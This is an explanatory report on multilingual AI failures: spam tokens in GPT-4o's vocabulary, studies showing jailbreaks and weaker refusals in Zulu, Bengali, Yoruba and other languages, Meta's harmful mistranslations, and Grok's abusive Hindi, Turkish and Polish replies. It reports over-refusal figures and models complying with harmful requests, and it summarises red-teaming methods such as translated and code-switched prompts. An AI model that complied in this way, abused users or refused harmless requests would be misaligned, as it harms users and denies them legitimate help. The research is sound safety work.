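Filtering works. Zhang and colleagues found that polluted tokens made up less than 1% of long tokens in five carefully selected Chinese collections, compared with 35% in Common Crawl's raw Chinese pages in 2024 and 80% in 2026. The Common Crawl figures come from one monthly crawl a year, so they may vary with the spam circulating at the time. Still, a developer building a vocabulary from raw Chinese web pages today would have a harder job than OpenAI had.

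### Later OpenAI models

OpenAI kept GPT-4o's vocabulary in later models. Zhang and colleagues noted on 26 August 2025 that GPT-5 and OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss, had the same polluted tokens. OpenAI's documentation, *gpt-oss*, confirms that the open models' tokenizer is GPT-4o's with extra tokens for formatting chats. *The Invisible Upgrade*, a newsletter article written before GPT-6, says that the later GPT-5 models also used GPT-4o's tokenizer.

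There is no good evidence on whether GPT-6's vocabulary contains Chinese spam. The August 2026 release of OpenAI's tokenizer software, *tiktoken 0.14.0* (Jain, 2026), still uses the GPT-4o vocabulary in its examples, but examples often remain after the models they were written for have been replaced. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-6 among current models with glitch tokens, but its source is a user's bug report about the model repeating itself endlessly, which is not evidence about Chinese spam.

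Some of the spam may have reached people who were not using Chinese. According to Zhang and colleagues, users of OpenAI's Codex began reporting in January 2026 that Chinese gambling phrases were appearing in the middle of programming work. Nobody has shown that the polluted tokens caused this, but a model that has learned a phrase as a single token can produce it in one wrong step.

Replacing a vocabulary takes a lot of computation because the embeddings belong to particular tokens, and, as Yao noted, a new tokenizer means training a new model from the beginning. Developers can work around bad tokens with less computation. Tang and colleagues keep the vocabulary and replace each glitch token with shorter tokens that spell the same text, just before the model reads it. On ten open models, this repaired 85% of glitch tokens on average and left normal tokens unchanged. They did not test OpenAI's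 models, but splitting the tokens had helped GPT-4o in Yang's experiment two years earlier.

### Why the scores looked good

According to OpenAI's figures, which Yao lists, the new tokenizer needed 1.4 times fewer tokens for Chinese, 1.7 times fewer for Russian and 2.9 times fewer for Hindi. Users pay by the token, so this was an improvement. Chinese text could be compressed better even though the vocabulary contained spam, because the 773 long polluted tokens take up only about 0.4% of the list and ordinary sentences still benefit from thousands of useful tokens. A compression score depends on how many tokens a text breaks into, regardless of what they mean. If the test text contains gambling advertisements, tokens for gambling slogans even improve the score.

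Tests of the model's answers would mostly have missed the problem too, since few exam questions or customer queries include the full name of a pornographic website. This is probably also why people discovered the problem by inspecting a technical file and not from a user's report of a strange conversation.

A Chinese reader who opened the list of longest tokens would have understood the problem within seconds. Shorter tokens are harder to recognize, as the labellers' reliance on Google shows. For example, the word for a pornographic film combines the characters for "wool" and "film", so a filter that checks one character at a time would flag neither.

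OpenAI could have found the problem before the release, without help from Chinese speakers outside the company. Das told MIT Technology Review that even automatically translating text that contained certain keywords would "get you 60% of the way there". An engineer who knew no Chinese could have pasted Cai's 100 tokens into a translation program and seen what most of them were.

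## Refusals that weaken in less-resourced languages

Anyone who could read Chinese could see what was wrong with GPT-4o's longest tokens. A missing refusal is harder to recognise because the user has no English reply to compare it with, and the same is true of a deadline missing from a Spanish-language answer about an election. Researchers documented weaker refusals in 2023 by comparing languages side by side, some of them using Google Translate.

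### Two tests of GPT-4 in 2023

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, took 520 harmful requests from a public English test set and put them to GPT-4 in English and twelve other languages. They translated the requests by machine and translated the answers back the same way. Then they judged for themselves whether GPT-4 had gone along with each request, refused it or produced something unclear. Seven of the thirteen languages give the general picture:

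| Language | Complied | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53% | 17% | 30% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43% | 45% | 12% |
| Hmong | 29% | 5% | 67% |
| Guarani | 16% | 18% | 66% |
| Bengali | 13% | 81% | 6% |
| Hindi | 7% | 92% | 2% |
| English | 1% | 99% | 0% |

The paper's best-known figure, a 79% success rate, is the share of requests that GPT-4 complied with in at least one of the top four languages, so it doesn't appear in these rows. Four independent attempts at those languages' individual rates would succeed at least once about 84% of the time, so much of the 79% comes from having four attempts. The combined figure is a sensible measure for a determined attacker, who can switch languages, but for someone who speaks only Zulu the rate is 53%, still more than fifty times the English rate.

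About two-thirds of the Hmong and Guarani answers were unclear. GPT-4 often just named the language or translated the request into English. The researchers did not work out how much of this came from bad translations and how much from GPT-4's weak command of the languages.

The method required no knowledge of Zulu, so the result is not an example of Zulu speakers noticing a fault. Yong and colleagues shared the result with OpenAI before publishing. It is unclear whether OpenAI's testers already knew about the fault.

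### Harmful answers without an attack

In the same month, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, distinguished two ways users get harmful answers. In the *intentional* case, a user adds an instruction written to defeat the model's safeguards. In the *unintentional* case, a user asks in their own language and the model answers where it would have refused in English. Their example is a question about how to hide self-harm, which a distressed Swahili speaker could ask without trying to defeat any safeguards. ChatGPT responded safely in English and Chinese, but not in Thai or Swahili.

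For the main test, native speakers translated 315 harmful English prompts into nine languages. The researchers grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl's web text, with high-resource languages above 1%, low-resource ones below 0.1%, and a middle group between. Without any added instruction, GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 0.95% of the English prompts, compared with an average of 3.60% in the high-resource languages and 10.16% in the low-resource ones (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese). The often-repeated finding that low-resource languages are three times as risky compares those two averages. The low-resource average is more than ten times the English rate, though the English rate represents only three prompts. ChatGPT's highest rate of unsafe answers was 28%, in Bengali, which has about 285 million native speakers.

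When the researchers attached the hostile instruction, GPT-4's rate rose to 28% in English and averaged 41% in the other languages. An attacker who already had such an instruction therefore gained comparatively little by changing language, whereas language accounted for most of the difference in the rate for people who weren't attacking.

"Unintentional" here describes the choice of language; the prompts themselves were harmful. Deng and colleagues drew 300 of the 315 from a red-teaming collection. Neither study measured how often Bengali speakers come across harmful content in everyday use, so the 10% figure does not represent that rate.

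Both teams tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and several languages appear in both papers. In Bengali, Yong's machine-translated requests succeeded 13.3% of the time and Deng's human-translated ones 12.7%. In Chinese, the figures were 2.7% and 3.5%. The requests differed, so the close match may be partly luck, but it suggests that poor machine translation did not cause the whole effect. The papers also classify languages differently. Deng's team classes Bengali as low-resource, while Yong's classes it as mid-resource. Hindi is high-resource in Yong's paper but low-resource in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*. Averages for "low-resource languages" therefore can't be compared directly across papers.

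A third test from that autumn, *All Languages Matter* (2023), found four widely used models less safe outside English. ChatGPT did worst on requests with no openly violent wording, where recognizing that someone could get hurt takes everyday knowledge. Ordinary users are more likely to ask such questions than to request a weapon.

### Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin

*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026), the most careful recent study of this kind, relies on people who speak the languages. The researchers assembled 400 harmful prompts in English, adapting 172 from existing test sets and writing 228 that drew on Nigerian ethnic groups, politics and institutions. A native speaker translated the prompts into Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that shares much of its vocabulary with English. For Yoruba, a linguist corrected a Google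 translation. The resulting 1,200 prompts across the three languages were divided equally among abusive language, harmful instructions, political manipulation and cultural stereotypes.

Two native speakers of each language read answers from six models and judged whether each answer was harmful, whether it was helpful and whether it showed that the model had understood the prompt. A third person settled disagreements. The published rates come from a sample of 2,160 answers, about 120 for each model in each language.

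The researchers define a model's *cross-lingual safety gap* as

gap = (harmful answers ÷ all prompts, in the language) − (harmful answers ÷ all prompts, in English)

A positive gap means that the model did more harm in that language than in English.

| Model | Refused, English | Refused, Yoruba | Harmful, English | Harmful, Yoruba | Harmful, Pidgin | Understood, Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
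| GPT-4o Mini | 47% | 1% | 18% | 41% | 23% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 0% | 16% | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| Aya 101 | 5% | 0% | 60% | 25% | 48% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 0% | 34% | 11% | 46% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69% | 55% | 13% | 6% | 12% | 92% |
| Qwen3 32B | 34% | 1% | 13% | 1% | 28% | 8% |

GPT-4o Mini has the largest gap, 23 points in Yoruba. In a sample of this size, that is roughly 49 harmful answers against 22, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The model understood most of the Yoruba prompts and refused almost none of them.

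Qwen3 32B had the lowest rate of harmful answers in Yoruba, but it understood only 8% of the prompts. In Pidgin, it understood 87% and gave harmful answers at more than twice its English rate. Aya 101 and Llama 3.1 8B also gave harmful answers less often in Yoruba than in English, and they too understood few of the prompts. Anyanwu and colleagues therefore recommend publishing a comprehension rate alongside any refusal or harm rate.

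Gemini 2.0 Flash understood 92% of the Yoruba prompts, refused more than half of them, and gave harmful answers to only 6%. A model can evidently be both competent and cautious in Yoruba, though the study can't show what Google did differently. Including a language in training isn't enough by itself. Aya 101 understood little, even though its developer trained it on 101 languages, including Yoruba.

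GPT-4o Mini was rated as understanding just 50% of the English prompts, which can't be right for a model that writes fluent English. It refused 47% of them, so the raters probably didn't count a curt refusal as a sign of understanding. Gemini refused 69% of the English prompts and still scored 98% for comprehension, so its refusals must have shown more clearly that it understood them. The comprehension scores are most trustworthy in Yoruba, where five of the six models refused almost nothing.

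Requests for cultural stereotypes in Pidgin were the prompts most likely to succeed, at 44% across all six models. Judging these stereotypes, like judging insults about caste, takes local knowledge. The general weakness in less-resourced languages had been public for three years, but the Nigerian raters showed its particular local form. None of the six models is a current flagship.

Yoruba and Pidgin speakers also mix their languages with English, a habit called *code-switching*. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, the systematic review of 50 studies, cites an experiment in which prompts that mixed languages got past GPT-3.5's safeguards 67% of the time and GPT-4's 40% of the time. The review points out that this is a normal way to talk in much of Africa, so testing it purely as an attack will miss the people who do it every day.

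### Local names and translated prompts

Most multilingual safety tests start from English prompts. According to the review, translation can change what a prompt means, and African languages have especially few tests of their own.

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, compared the two approaches across 60 languages. They turned 200 harmful English requests into templates with blanks, then translated the templates. They filled the blanks with general terms in one version and with the names of local groups, organisations or events in another. A third version used harmless terms, to check whether models also refused ordinary questions. Language models translated the templates, chose the local names and scored the answers. Fluent speakers of 11 languages rated a sample of the prompts at about 4.4 out of 5 for naturalness.

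| Model | Complied, English | Complied, translated | Complied, local names | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 31.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Apertus 8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 12.2% | 10.2% |
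| Apertus 70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 0.0% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 25.1% |

Olmo had a perfect safety score in English but complied with nearly one in seven requests in other languages. Llama 3.3 70B was most vulnerable in English, although the Nigerian raters had found it about twice as harmful in Yoruba. The studies used different requests, but Llama's poor comprehension of Yoruba may also explain some of the disagreement. It had understood less than a third of the Yoruba prompts, and Neuwinger's automatic judge looked for unsafe compliance, so it counted muddled answers as safe.

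Local names made most of the models less likely to comply, but they exposed different failures. When Neuwinger and colleagues kept the wording fixed and changed only the names, the two versions succeeded at about the same rate, but often on different requests. Of the requests that worked in either version, 40 to 45% worked in both. Of the rest, about 45% worked only with the local name. By that count, a test using only general terms would miss roughly a quarter of the requests that could succeed.

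Some of that quarter may have little to do with local culture, because a second set of general terms would also have turned up new failures. The same study found that trying only one set of terms per template missed about half of the templates that could fail. The fairest comparison would give both versions the same number of tries and count the failures that appeared only with local names.

Researchers can also use prompts written in the language being tested instead of translating them from English. For *AlbanianLLMSafety*, Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj (2026) collected 2,951 short prompts written directly in Albanian. Many imitate a young or vulnerable person asking about self-harm, health or pressure at school. The prompts are in standard written Albanian, so they lack the slang and dialect people often use to ask such questions. The researchers have not published results for any model.

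Refusal tests miss some harm. The review describes work by Isa Inuwa-Dutse, who found in 2025 that GPT-OSS 20B, answering in Hausa, recommended toxic local products as safe for people. Neuwinger's team found that the same model complied with almost no harmful requests. A person who asks whether a product is safe has made a reasonable request and needs correct information rather than a refusal. Only someone who knows the product can tell that the model's answer is wrong.

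### Why refusals weaken

Deng and colleagues blame weaker refusals on the shortage of safety training in languages other than English. If they are right, adding examples should help, and in Neuwinger's experiments it did. After training on multilingual refusals and harmless answers, the smaller Olmo 3 7B complied with 2.9% of harmful requests, down from 21.5%. Models improved nearly as much in languages missing from the new training data as in those it included. But Olmo's refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.7% to 19.8%, and its score on a mathematics test fell from 83% to 76%.

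One earlier study in the systematic review found that safety training mainly helps in languages that were well represented in the text the model first learned from. Another found that refusals in different languages have a similar structure inside a model. A model may therefore be able to refuse in Yoruba but fail to recognise that a request is harmful. In that case, it is hard to tell whether the safety training transferred poorly or the model understood the request poorly.

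*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* tried to separate them. Its authors wrote two answers to each prompt, one that agreed with the user's premise and one that declined or disagreed, and measured which the model found more probable. Each answer's score was the average

*S* = (1/*N*) × Σ log *P*(token *i* | the prompt and the earlier tokens)

over its *N* tokens. The model wrote nothing, so bad grammar couldn't affect the result. All six models favoured the agreeing answer more often in languages nearly absent from their instruction training, such as Khmer, Lao and Burmese, than in high-resource ones. The difference ranged from 11 points for Llama 3.1 8B to 36 for Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages. In the low-resource languages that its developers had trained it for, Sarvam-M showed no such penalty.

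Models tested with this method still have to read the language, even though they don't have to write it. A model that can't follow a prompt in Lao will choose the answer with the more familiar wording, whatever the prompt was about. The results by topic also suggest a general weakness in these languages. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the difference was 18 points on neutral subjects such as technology and 20 points on dangerous ones such as illegal activities. If the model had lost only its safety training in these languages, the difference on neutral subjects should have been much smaller.

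The paper also reports more agreement in languages where the tokenizer splits words into many pieces. This splitting might make it harder for a model to connect a Khmer word with what it learned about danger in English. But tokenizers split words most in languages with little training text, so it is hard to tell whether the splitting or the lack of text is the cause.

### Who judges the answers

Scoring errors could make the gap look larger or smaller than it is. Deng's team translated the answers into English and had GPT-4 label them, including those GPT-4 had written. On a preliminary set of prompts, its labels agreed closely with people's, at 0.86 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the people read the same English translations, so a mistranslation would have affected both sets of labels.

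The judge in the 60-language study was gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model for checking text against a written policy. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* includes an initial evaluation in several languages, but it tested the model as a chatbot rather than as a judge. Neuwinger's team had two judges from another model family rescore 5,000 of the answers, and the main results were in the same direction, though all three judges could still be weak in the same languages.

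Anyanwu's team used human raters because they consider automatic judges unreliable in Yoruba and Pidgin. They cite an earlier test in which one safety model's score for spotting violations fell from 37 out of 100 in English to 1.4 in African-language conditions. They did not also run an automatic judge, so the study doesn't show how much its ratings of these answers would have differed from the human ones.

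### Safety results from developers

Developers test far more answers than any of these researchers do, but they publish few results by language. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* gives a single figure for safety in multiple languages, a change of less than 0.2 percentage points from Gemini 3.0 Pro on an automated test. This figure doesn't show how often the model fails, and because it pools languages, it could hide a bad result in one of them. Google has since released newer models, including Gemini 4 Argon, whose card is dated October 2026 on Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page.

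According to the summary in *Section 8*, Anthropic found that 97.84% of Claude Mythos Preview's responses to harmful requests were harmless, with minimal differences between Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. None of these languages is as poorly resourced as Yoruba or Zulu, though Hindi comes closest. The overall score also hid the model's failures on more than a quarter of requests about illegal and controlled substances. It could similarly hide poor results in a language that made up a small part of the test.

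Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) acknowledges that output quality varies by language. Anthropic had first reported an accuracy gap between English and some low-resource languages with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

A model can become more accurate in a language without becoming safer in it, because it will also understand more of the harmful requests people make in that language. Qwen3 32B's rate of harmful answers was 1% in Yoruba and 28% in Pidgin, which it mostly understands. The Yoruba rate would probably rise if the developer taught the model more Yoruba without working on its refusals.

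## Mistranslations by Meta from Kannada and Arabic

The Nigerian raters who judged answers in Yoruba could read both the question and the reply. People who rely on machine translation usually read only the translation, so it is hard for them to notice when it is wrong. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, translates posts and profiles automatically. *Automated Misinformation*, a 2022 workshop paper, reports that when Meta announced NLLB, a model covering 200 languages, it expected the model to support 25 billion translations a day. If one in a million seriously changed the meaning, Meta would publish 25,000 bad errors every day. Three errors, one from Kannada and two from Arabic, attracted enough attention that the company apologised.

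### A false death notice in Karnataka

B. Saroja Devi, an actress in Kannada, Tamil, Telugu and Hindi films, died on 14 July 2025. The next day Siddaramaiah, then chief minister of the southern Indian state of Karnataka, posted a tribute on Facebook and Instagram in Kannada, the state's official language. KVN's *Karnataka CM Siddaramaiah slams Meta over Facebook's faulty Kannada translation feature* paraphrases the post as saying that he "paid floral tribute" to her. According to NDTV's *Meta Apologises After Facebook's Auto-Translation Declared Siddaramaiah Dead*, the automatic English version began, "Chief Minister Siddaramaiah passed away yesterday multilingual star, senior actress B." The fragment that followed described someone taking *darshan* (a respectful viewing) of Saroja Devi's body.

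Meta blamed its machine translation model, according to The Week's *Meta apologises for inaccurate Kannada translation claims to have fixed issue* (2025), and gave no further explanation. The English breaks off right after the initial "B.", which suggests that the software may have mistaken that full stop for the end of a sentence and translated the two halves separately. Kannada puts the verb at the end of a sentence, and a description such as "who died yesterday" comes before the person it describes. Word for word, a Kannada sentence with the intended meaning would run roughly "Chief Minister Siddaramaiah yesterday-died multilingual star, senior actress B. Saroja Devi's body viewed". If the software split it after "B.", the first half would have contained the chief minister's name and the words for "died yesterday", but not the main verb, "viewed". The obvious English sentence to make from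 those pieces is that the chief minister died.

Screenshots of the translation spread quickly, and many people noticed the bad English without realising that a machine had written it. One Facebook user joked that the chief minister's office needed English teachers, although the words "Rate this translation" were visible in the same screenshot, according to DigitEYE India's *Siddaramaiah’s tweet on Saroja Devi’s demise translated as he passed away*. Factly's *CM Siddaramaiah’s office didn’t announce his death* found the same misunderstanding in other viral posts.

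Siddaramaiah's media adviser, K V Prabhakar, complained to Meta by email. The Week dates the email to Wednesday 16 July, while BBC's *Meta apologises after auto-translated post declares India minister 'dead'* dates it to Thursday, when Siddaramaiah published a screenshot of it. In the text printed by South First (2025), Prabhakar wrote that translations from Kannada were "frequently inaccurate and, in some cases, grossly misleading", and that many readers might not realise they were reading a translation. That text does not mention the false death notice. Prabhakar asked Meta to suspend automatic translation from Kannada until it was reliably more accurate, and to work with Kannada language experts.

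Meta replied through the press that Thursday evening: "We fixed an issue that briefly caused this inaccurate Kannada translation." The statement addressed one bad translation, but Prabhakar had complained about a general problem. According to the BBC, Meta did not comment on whether it would suspend the feature.

On Friday the Instagram translation was still wrong, stating that the actress "who passed away yesterday, paid his last respects". Yasmin (2025), in *Meta apologises for wrong translation that declared Indian chief minister dead*, found a much better translation on Facebook, which correctly said that Saroja Devi had died. But this may have been a translation of a different tribute. The faulty translation described the chief minister in the third person, while the better one was in the first person and went on to praise Saroja Devi's acting. DigitEYE India also says that the chief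 minister's account had deleted the original Facebook post. If it was a different tribute, the better translation is weak evidence that Meta had fixed the fault.

Prabhakar's email meets the definition of early detection, though it preceded Meta's acknowledgement by only about a day. Unlike Deepa Gupta's complaint about Bing, it depended on knowing a language other than English. The chief minister's office had written the original Kannada text and could read Meta's English translation of it.

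### An arrest over a morning greeting

On 15 October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph on Facebook of himself beside a bulldozer in Beitar Illit, an Israeli settlement in the West Bank. Facebook translated the caption, an Arabic greeting, as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, according to Haaretz's *Israel Arrests Palestinian Because Facebook Translated 'Good Morning' to 'Attack Them'* (2017).

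Attackers had used bulldozers before, and the police thought he was threatening to do the same. They arrested him on suspicion of incitement before any Arabic-speaking officer had read the caption. The officers realised their mistake only while questioning him and released him after a few hours. A police spokeswoman confirmed the mistake to Magid (*Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post*, 2017).

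The greeting was colloquial, which probably contributed to the error. Readers commenting on Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017) identified the word in the photograph as يصبحهم, short for a phrase that means roughly "may God make them spend the morning well". They suggested several ways to get from there to violence:

| Possible cause | Resulting word or sense |
|---|---|
| The system replaced one letter | يذبحهم, "he slaughters them" |
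| The system dropped one letter | يصبهم, which can mean "hurt them" |
| The system chose a rare dictionary sense | "to attack in the morning" |

The dropped letter best explains the English "hurt them", because a system that matched the word to "slaughter" would probably have produced a stronger verb. Facebook did not confirm any of these explanations. In its apology, engineering manager Necip Fazil Ayan said such mistakes "might happen from time to time" and that the company had taken steps to address this one. Gizmodo's *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates ‘Good Morning’ as ‘Attack Them’* prints the apology in full.

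Two months before the arrest, Facebook had announced a move to neural machine translation, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Ayan said at the time that Facebook's task was harder than most because its users write so informally. The company therefore knew about the general weakness, if not about this word. Like a chatbot, a neural translation system typically writes one token at a time, favouring whatever usually follows the words it has already written in the target language. When the original contains a word the system hardly knows, it can still produce a smooth sentence that has little to do with what the person wrote. Translation researchers were among the first to call such output a *hallucination*, a word people now use for chatbot errors of all kinds.

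### "Terrorists" in Instagram profiles

In October 2023, shortly after the Israel–Hamas war began, the TikTok user ytkingkhan posted a video about a fault in Instagram's translations. According to 404 Media, he tested the feature on his profile, which contained the English word "Palestinian", a Palestinian flag and the Arabic phrase *alhamdulillah*, "praise be to God". When he pressed "See translation", Instagram produced "Praise be to god, Palestinian terrorists are fighting for their freedom."

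He then removed the English word and the flag, and the system correctly translated the Arabic phrase as "Thank God". This showed that the false words appeared only when the phrase stood next to "Palestinian" or the flag. He was not Palestinian. A friend who did not want to be named had noticed the problem first and told him about it.

Gabriel Nicholas and Aliya Bhatia, researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology, gave 404 Media a likely explanation. Modern translation systems use the surrounding words to interpret each word, and they learn from online text, which often mentions Palestinians and terrorism together. The system may have learned that association and added it to the translation. The test result fits this explanation, but Nicholas and Bhatia stressed that they could not be certain because Meta had not disclosed which model Instagram used. A shortage of Arabic dialect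 text, which Meta's researchers had acknowledged, is a less likely cause here because *alhamdulillah* is common in every kind of Arabic.

Meta apologised and said it had "fixed a problem that briefly caused inappropriate Arabic translations in some of our products". Six days later it still had not explained the cause to 404 Media. The Markup (2024) reported the following February that Meta still had not explained exactly how this or other mistakes affecting Palestinian users had happened.

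### Who can detect a mistranslation

Readers can't tell from a fluent translation alone that it is wrong. "Hurt them" is good English, and the bulldozer in the photograph seemed to support it. The person who wrote the original may not notice the error either. As Siddaramaiah pointed out, Facebook shows translations according to each viewer's settings, so an author who uses the site in Kannada normally sees only the Kannada. Someone who reads both languages has little reason to press "See translation", so an error can stay up until a bilingual reader happens to look at both versions.

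The Kannada case fits this argument less well than the Arabic ones. In *Meta apologizes after auto-translation mistakenly announces Indian state chief minister’s death*, Orie calls the English translation "garbled", and readers who knew no Kannada could see something had gone wrong. Anyone who had seen Siddaramaiah on the news that day also knew he was alive. But these readers could not tell whether the mistake was in the post or in the translation, and some of them wrongly blamed his office.

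People who read only one of the languages can also compare two translation programs. A Language Log reader put the 2017 greeting into Google's program and got "Become them", which is nonsense but should have been enough to make a police officer look for an Arabic speaker. Agreement between two programs would be less informative, because they may have learned the same mistake from similar text. A reader with one language can only suspect an error, and someone who reads the original is needed to establish what the author wrote. Staff who read a user's complaint in machine translation need the same help.

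*Automated Misinformation* took this into account when it tested the public version of NLLB by translating a few dozen English news headlines, mostly political, into Tamil, a language related to Kannada. It set aside the translations that were incomplete, about 27%, and looked for false information in the rest, which conveyed a complete meaning and which a Tamil reader would have had less reason to doubt.

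### How the errors reached Meta

| Case | Who raised it | How it probably reached Meta | Time to a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting, 2017 | Police, then Haaretz | Press reports and posts on Twitter | About a week |
| Instagram profiles, 2023 | An unnamed friend, then ytkingkhan | A viral video or other users' reports | About three hours |
| Death notice, 2025 | The chief minister's office | An email and the press | Two days; Instagram still wrong after three |

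These times are approximate. Al-Sibai reports in *Instagram Apologizes for Bug that Added “Terrorist” to Palestinian User Bios* that ytkingkhan guessed the three hours from the timestamps on his Instagram story. That period also includes a failed fix, after which the profile read "Palestinian terrorists" followed by the flag and "Praise be to Allah". In 2017, Facebook may have acted well before its apology, which was the first public mention of its steps.

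On these figures, the chief minister's formal complaint got a slower and less complete correction than a TikTok video by someone who called himself "a small creator". This may have more to do with the kind of fault than with who complained. An engineer can block one offensive phrase in an afternoon, but a system that confuses who did what in a Kannada sentence may need new training data. The war also gave Meta a strong reason to hurry. It isn't certain that the video prompted the correction. When 404 Media contacted Instagram, a spokesperson replied immediately that the problem was already fixed, and Meta has not said who reported it.

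Meta's public statements from 2023 and 2025 are almost identical. In both, the company says it fixed a problem that "briefly" caused bad translations, and apologizes. Neither mentions a change to how users report mistranslations. Bhatia had suggested that Meta disclose its models, their languages and the sources of their training data. Nicholas had suggested that it bring in Arabic-language researchers to catch such errors sooner, and Prabhakar made a similar request for Kannada experts two years later.

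An ordinary Kannada speaker whose family death notice was translated into nonsense would have had fewer options. According to Siddaramaiah, Facebook users could not turn off the translations that others saw of their posts. They could delete the post, as the construction worker did after his arrest, or add their own English version. They could also press "Rate this translation", a link that appears in the screenshots from both 2017 and 2025. Low ratings might help engineers find the languages Facebook translates poorly over time, but engineers can't learn from a rating alone that a particular translation falsely reports a death or has put someone in danger.

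Public complaints do not always work either. Ytkingkhan wanted to alert Meta on TikTok but could not find an official account there. In 2017, people used Twitter to tell Facebook about the mistranslated greeting, but a Language Log reader noted two days after Haaretz's story that nobody from the company had answered. Another reader complained that Facebook had translated a standard Hebrew holiday greeting as "Merry Christmas" from Hanukkah until at least Passover, about four months later. The reader wrote that Hebrew speakers had grumbled to each other but found no effective way to tell the company, and that Facebook eventually stopped translating the greeting.

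## Grok's abusive replies in Hindi, Turkish and Polish

Hebrew speakers who disliked Facebook's translations could not find anyone at the company to tell, but complaining about Grok is easier. Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which now operates as SpaceX Super Intelligence, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). When a user tags Grok in a post on X, the social network Musk also owns, it replies publicly under the post, where anyone can see the reply and complain about it.

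In March 2025, Grok swore at Indian users in Hindi. In July, it insulted politicians in Turkish and Polish during the same days that it praised Hitler in English. Hindi speakers saw the July failure almost four months early only if the two episodes had the same cause.

### The Hindi replies of March 2025

A user called Toka asked Grok to list Toka's "10 best mutuals", meaning accounts that follow each other. When no answer came, Toka posted a Hindi expletive, according to NDTV. Grok then supplied the list along with misogynistic insults in Hindi, as BBC's *Why Elon Musk's Grok is kicking up a storm in India* (2025) describes. It later wrote, in Hindi spelled with Latin letters, that it had only been having a little fun. (OECD's *Grok AI's Abusive Response on Social Media* (2025), an entry in a public incident monitor, dates the episode to 15 March.)

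The reply drew two million views, and other people began provoking Grok. Users soon turned to political questions. Grok rated the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi more honest than Prime Minister Narendra Modi and wrote that Modi's interviews "often seemed scripted", which delighted the government's critics.

On 19 March, PTI's *IT Ministry examining issue of Grok using Hindi slang, abuses* (2025) reported that India's IT ministry was asking X why Grok was using Hindi slang and abuse. Agrawal's *Govt 'in touch with' X over Grok's responses* (2025) reported that officials wanted to understand how Grok could produce profanity in Indian languages, including Hindi in Latin letters, but had sent no formal notice. Musk responded to the BBC's article that Saturday with a laughing emoji.

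Musk had promised an edgy, unfiltered chatbot and, judging by the emoji, seemed pleased with this one, which makes it harder to call the Hindi replies a model failure. The misogynistic insults are harder to defend than the swearing, but xAI did not say what it thought of either when the journalist Kapoor asked. Kapoor's *Unfiltered with Grok* (2025) reported on 9 April, three weeks after the ministry's questions, that Grok could still answer insults with Hindi expletives, and xAI had made no visible change by then.

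### The July replies, day by day

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 4 July | Musk announces that xAI has "improved @Grok significantly" |
| 5–6 July | xAI instructs Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims |
| Tuesday 8 July, 8 a.m. in Warsaw | Another xAI update goes live (11 p.m. on Monday in California) |
| Tuesday 8 July | Grok insults politicians in Polish and Turkish and praises Hitler in English; xAI starts deleting posts and pauses Grok's replies |
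| Wednesday 9 July | A court in Ankara blocks some of Grok's posts; Poland complains to the European Commission |
| Friday 11 July | xAI publishes its explanation |

English speakers were looking for changes in Grok from the start. NBC News' *Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot, seems to get right-wing update* reports that users tested Grok after Musk's announcement and found that it appeared to condone a slur it had largely condemned a month earlier. OECD's *Grok AI Spreads Politically Biased and Antisemitic Content After 'Improvements'* (2025) is dated Sunday 6 July. Agence Europe's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts* also dates the first antisemitic posts to that weekend.

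Grok posted abusive replies in Polish on Tuesday. One called Prime Minister Donald Tusk a traitor who had sold Poland to Germany and the EU, and had more than 880,000 views before it disappeared, according to Notes from Poland. PAP's *Polish deputy PM outraged by tweets published by Musk's AI model* reports that Grok also produced offensive posts about Tusk's main adversary, Jarosław Kaczyński, and the late Pope John Paul II. Anadolu Agency's *Türkiye launches investigation into offensive posts by Grok AI* (2025) dates the Turkish abuse mainly to the same day. That abuse targeted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, his late mother, and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey.

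The update's timing gave people in both countries a head start on Americans. It went live at 8 a.m. in Warsaw and 9 a.m. in Istanbul and ran for 16 hours, so Poles and Turks had it for a full waking day, while most Americans slept through the first part. xAI says it noticed the bad replies on "the morning of July 8". If that means morning in California, it was already afternoon or evening in Poland. OECD's *Grok AI Update Causes Offensive and Harmful Outputs on X Platform* (2025) lists eight Polish press reports from that Tuesday. They have dates but no times, so they can't show that Poles raised the alarm before anyone else. If Poles did, the time zone was probably a bigger reason than the language.

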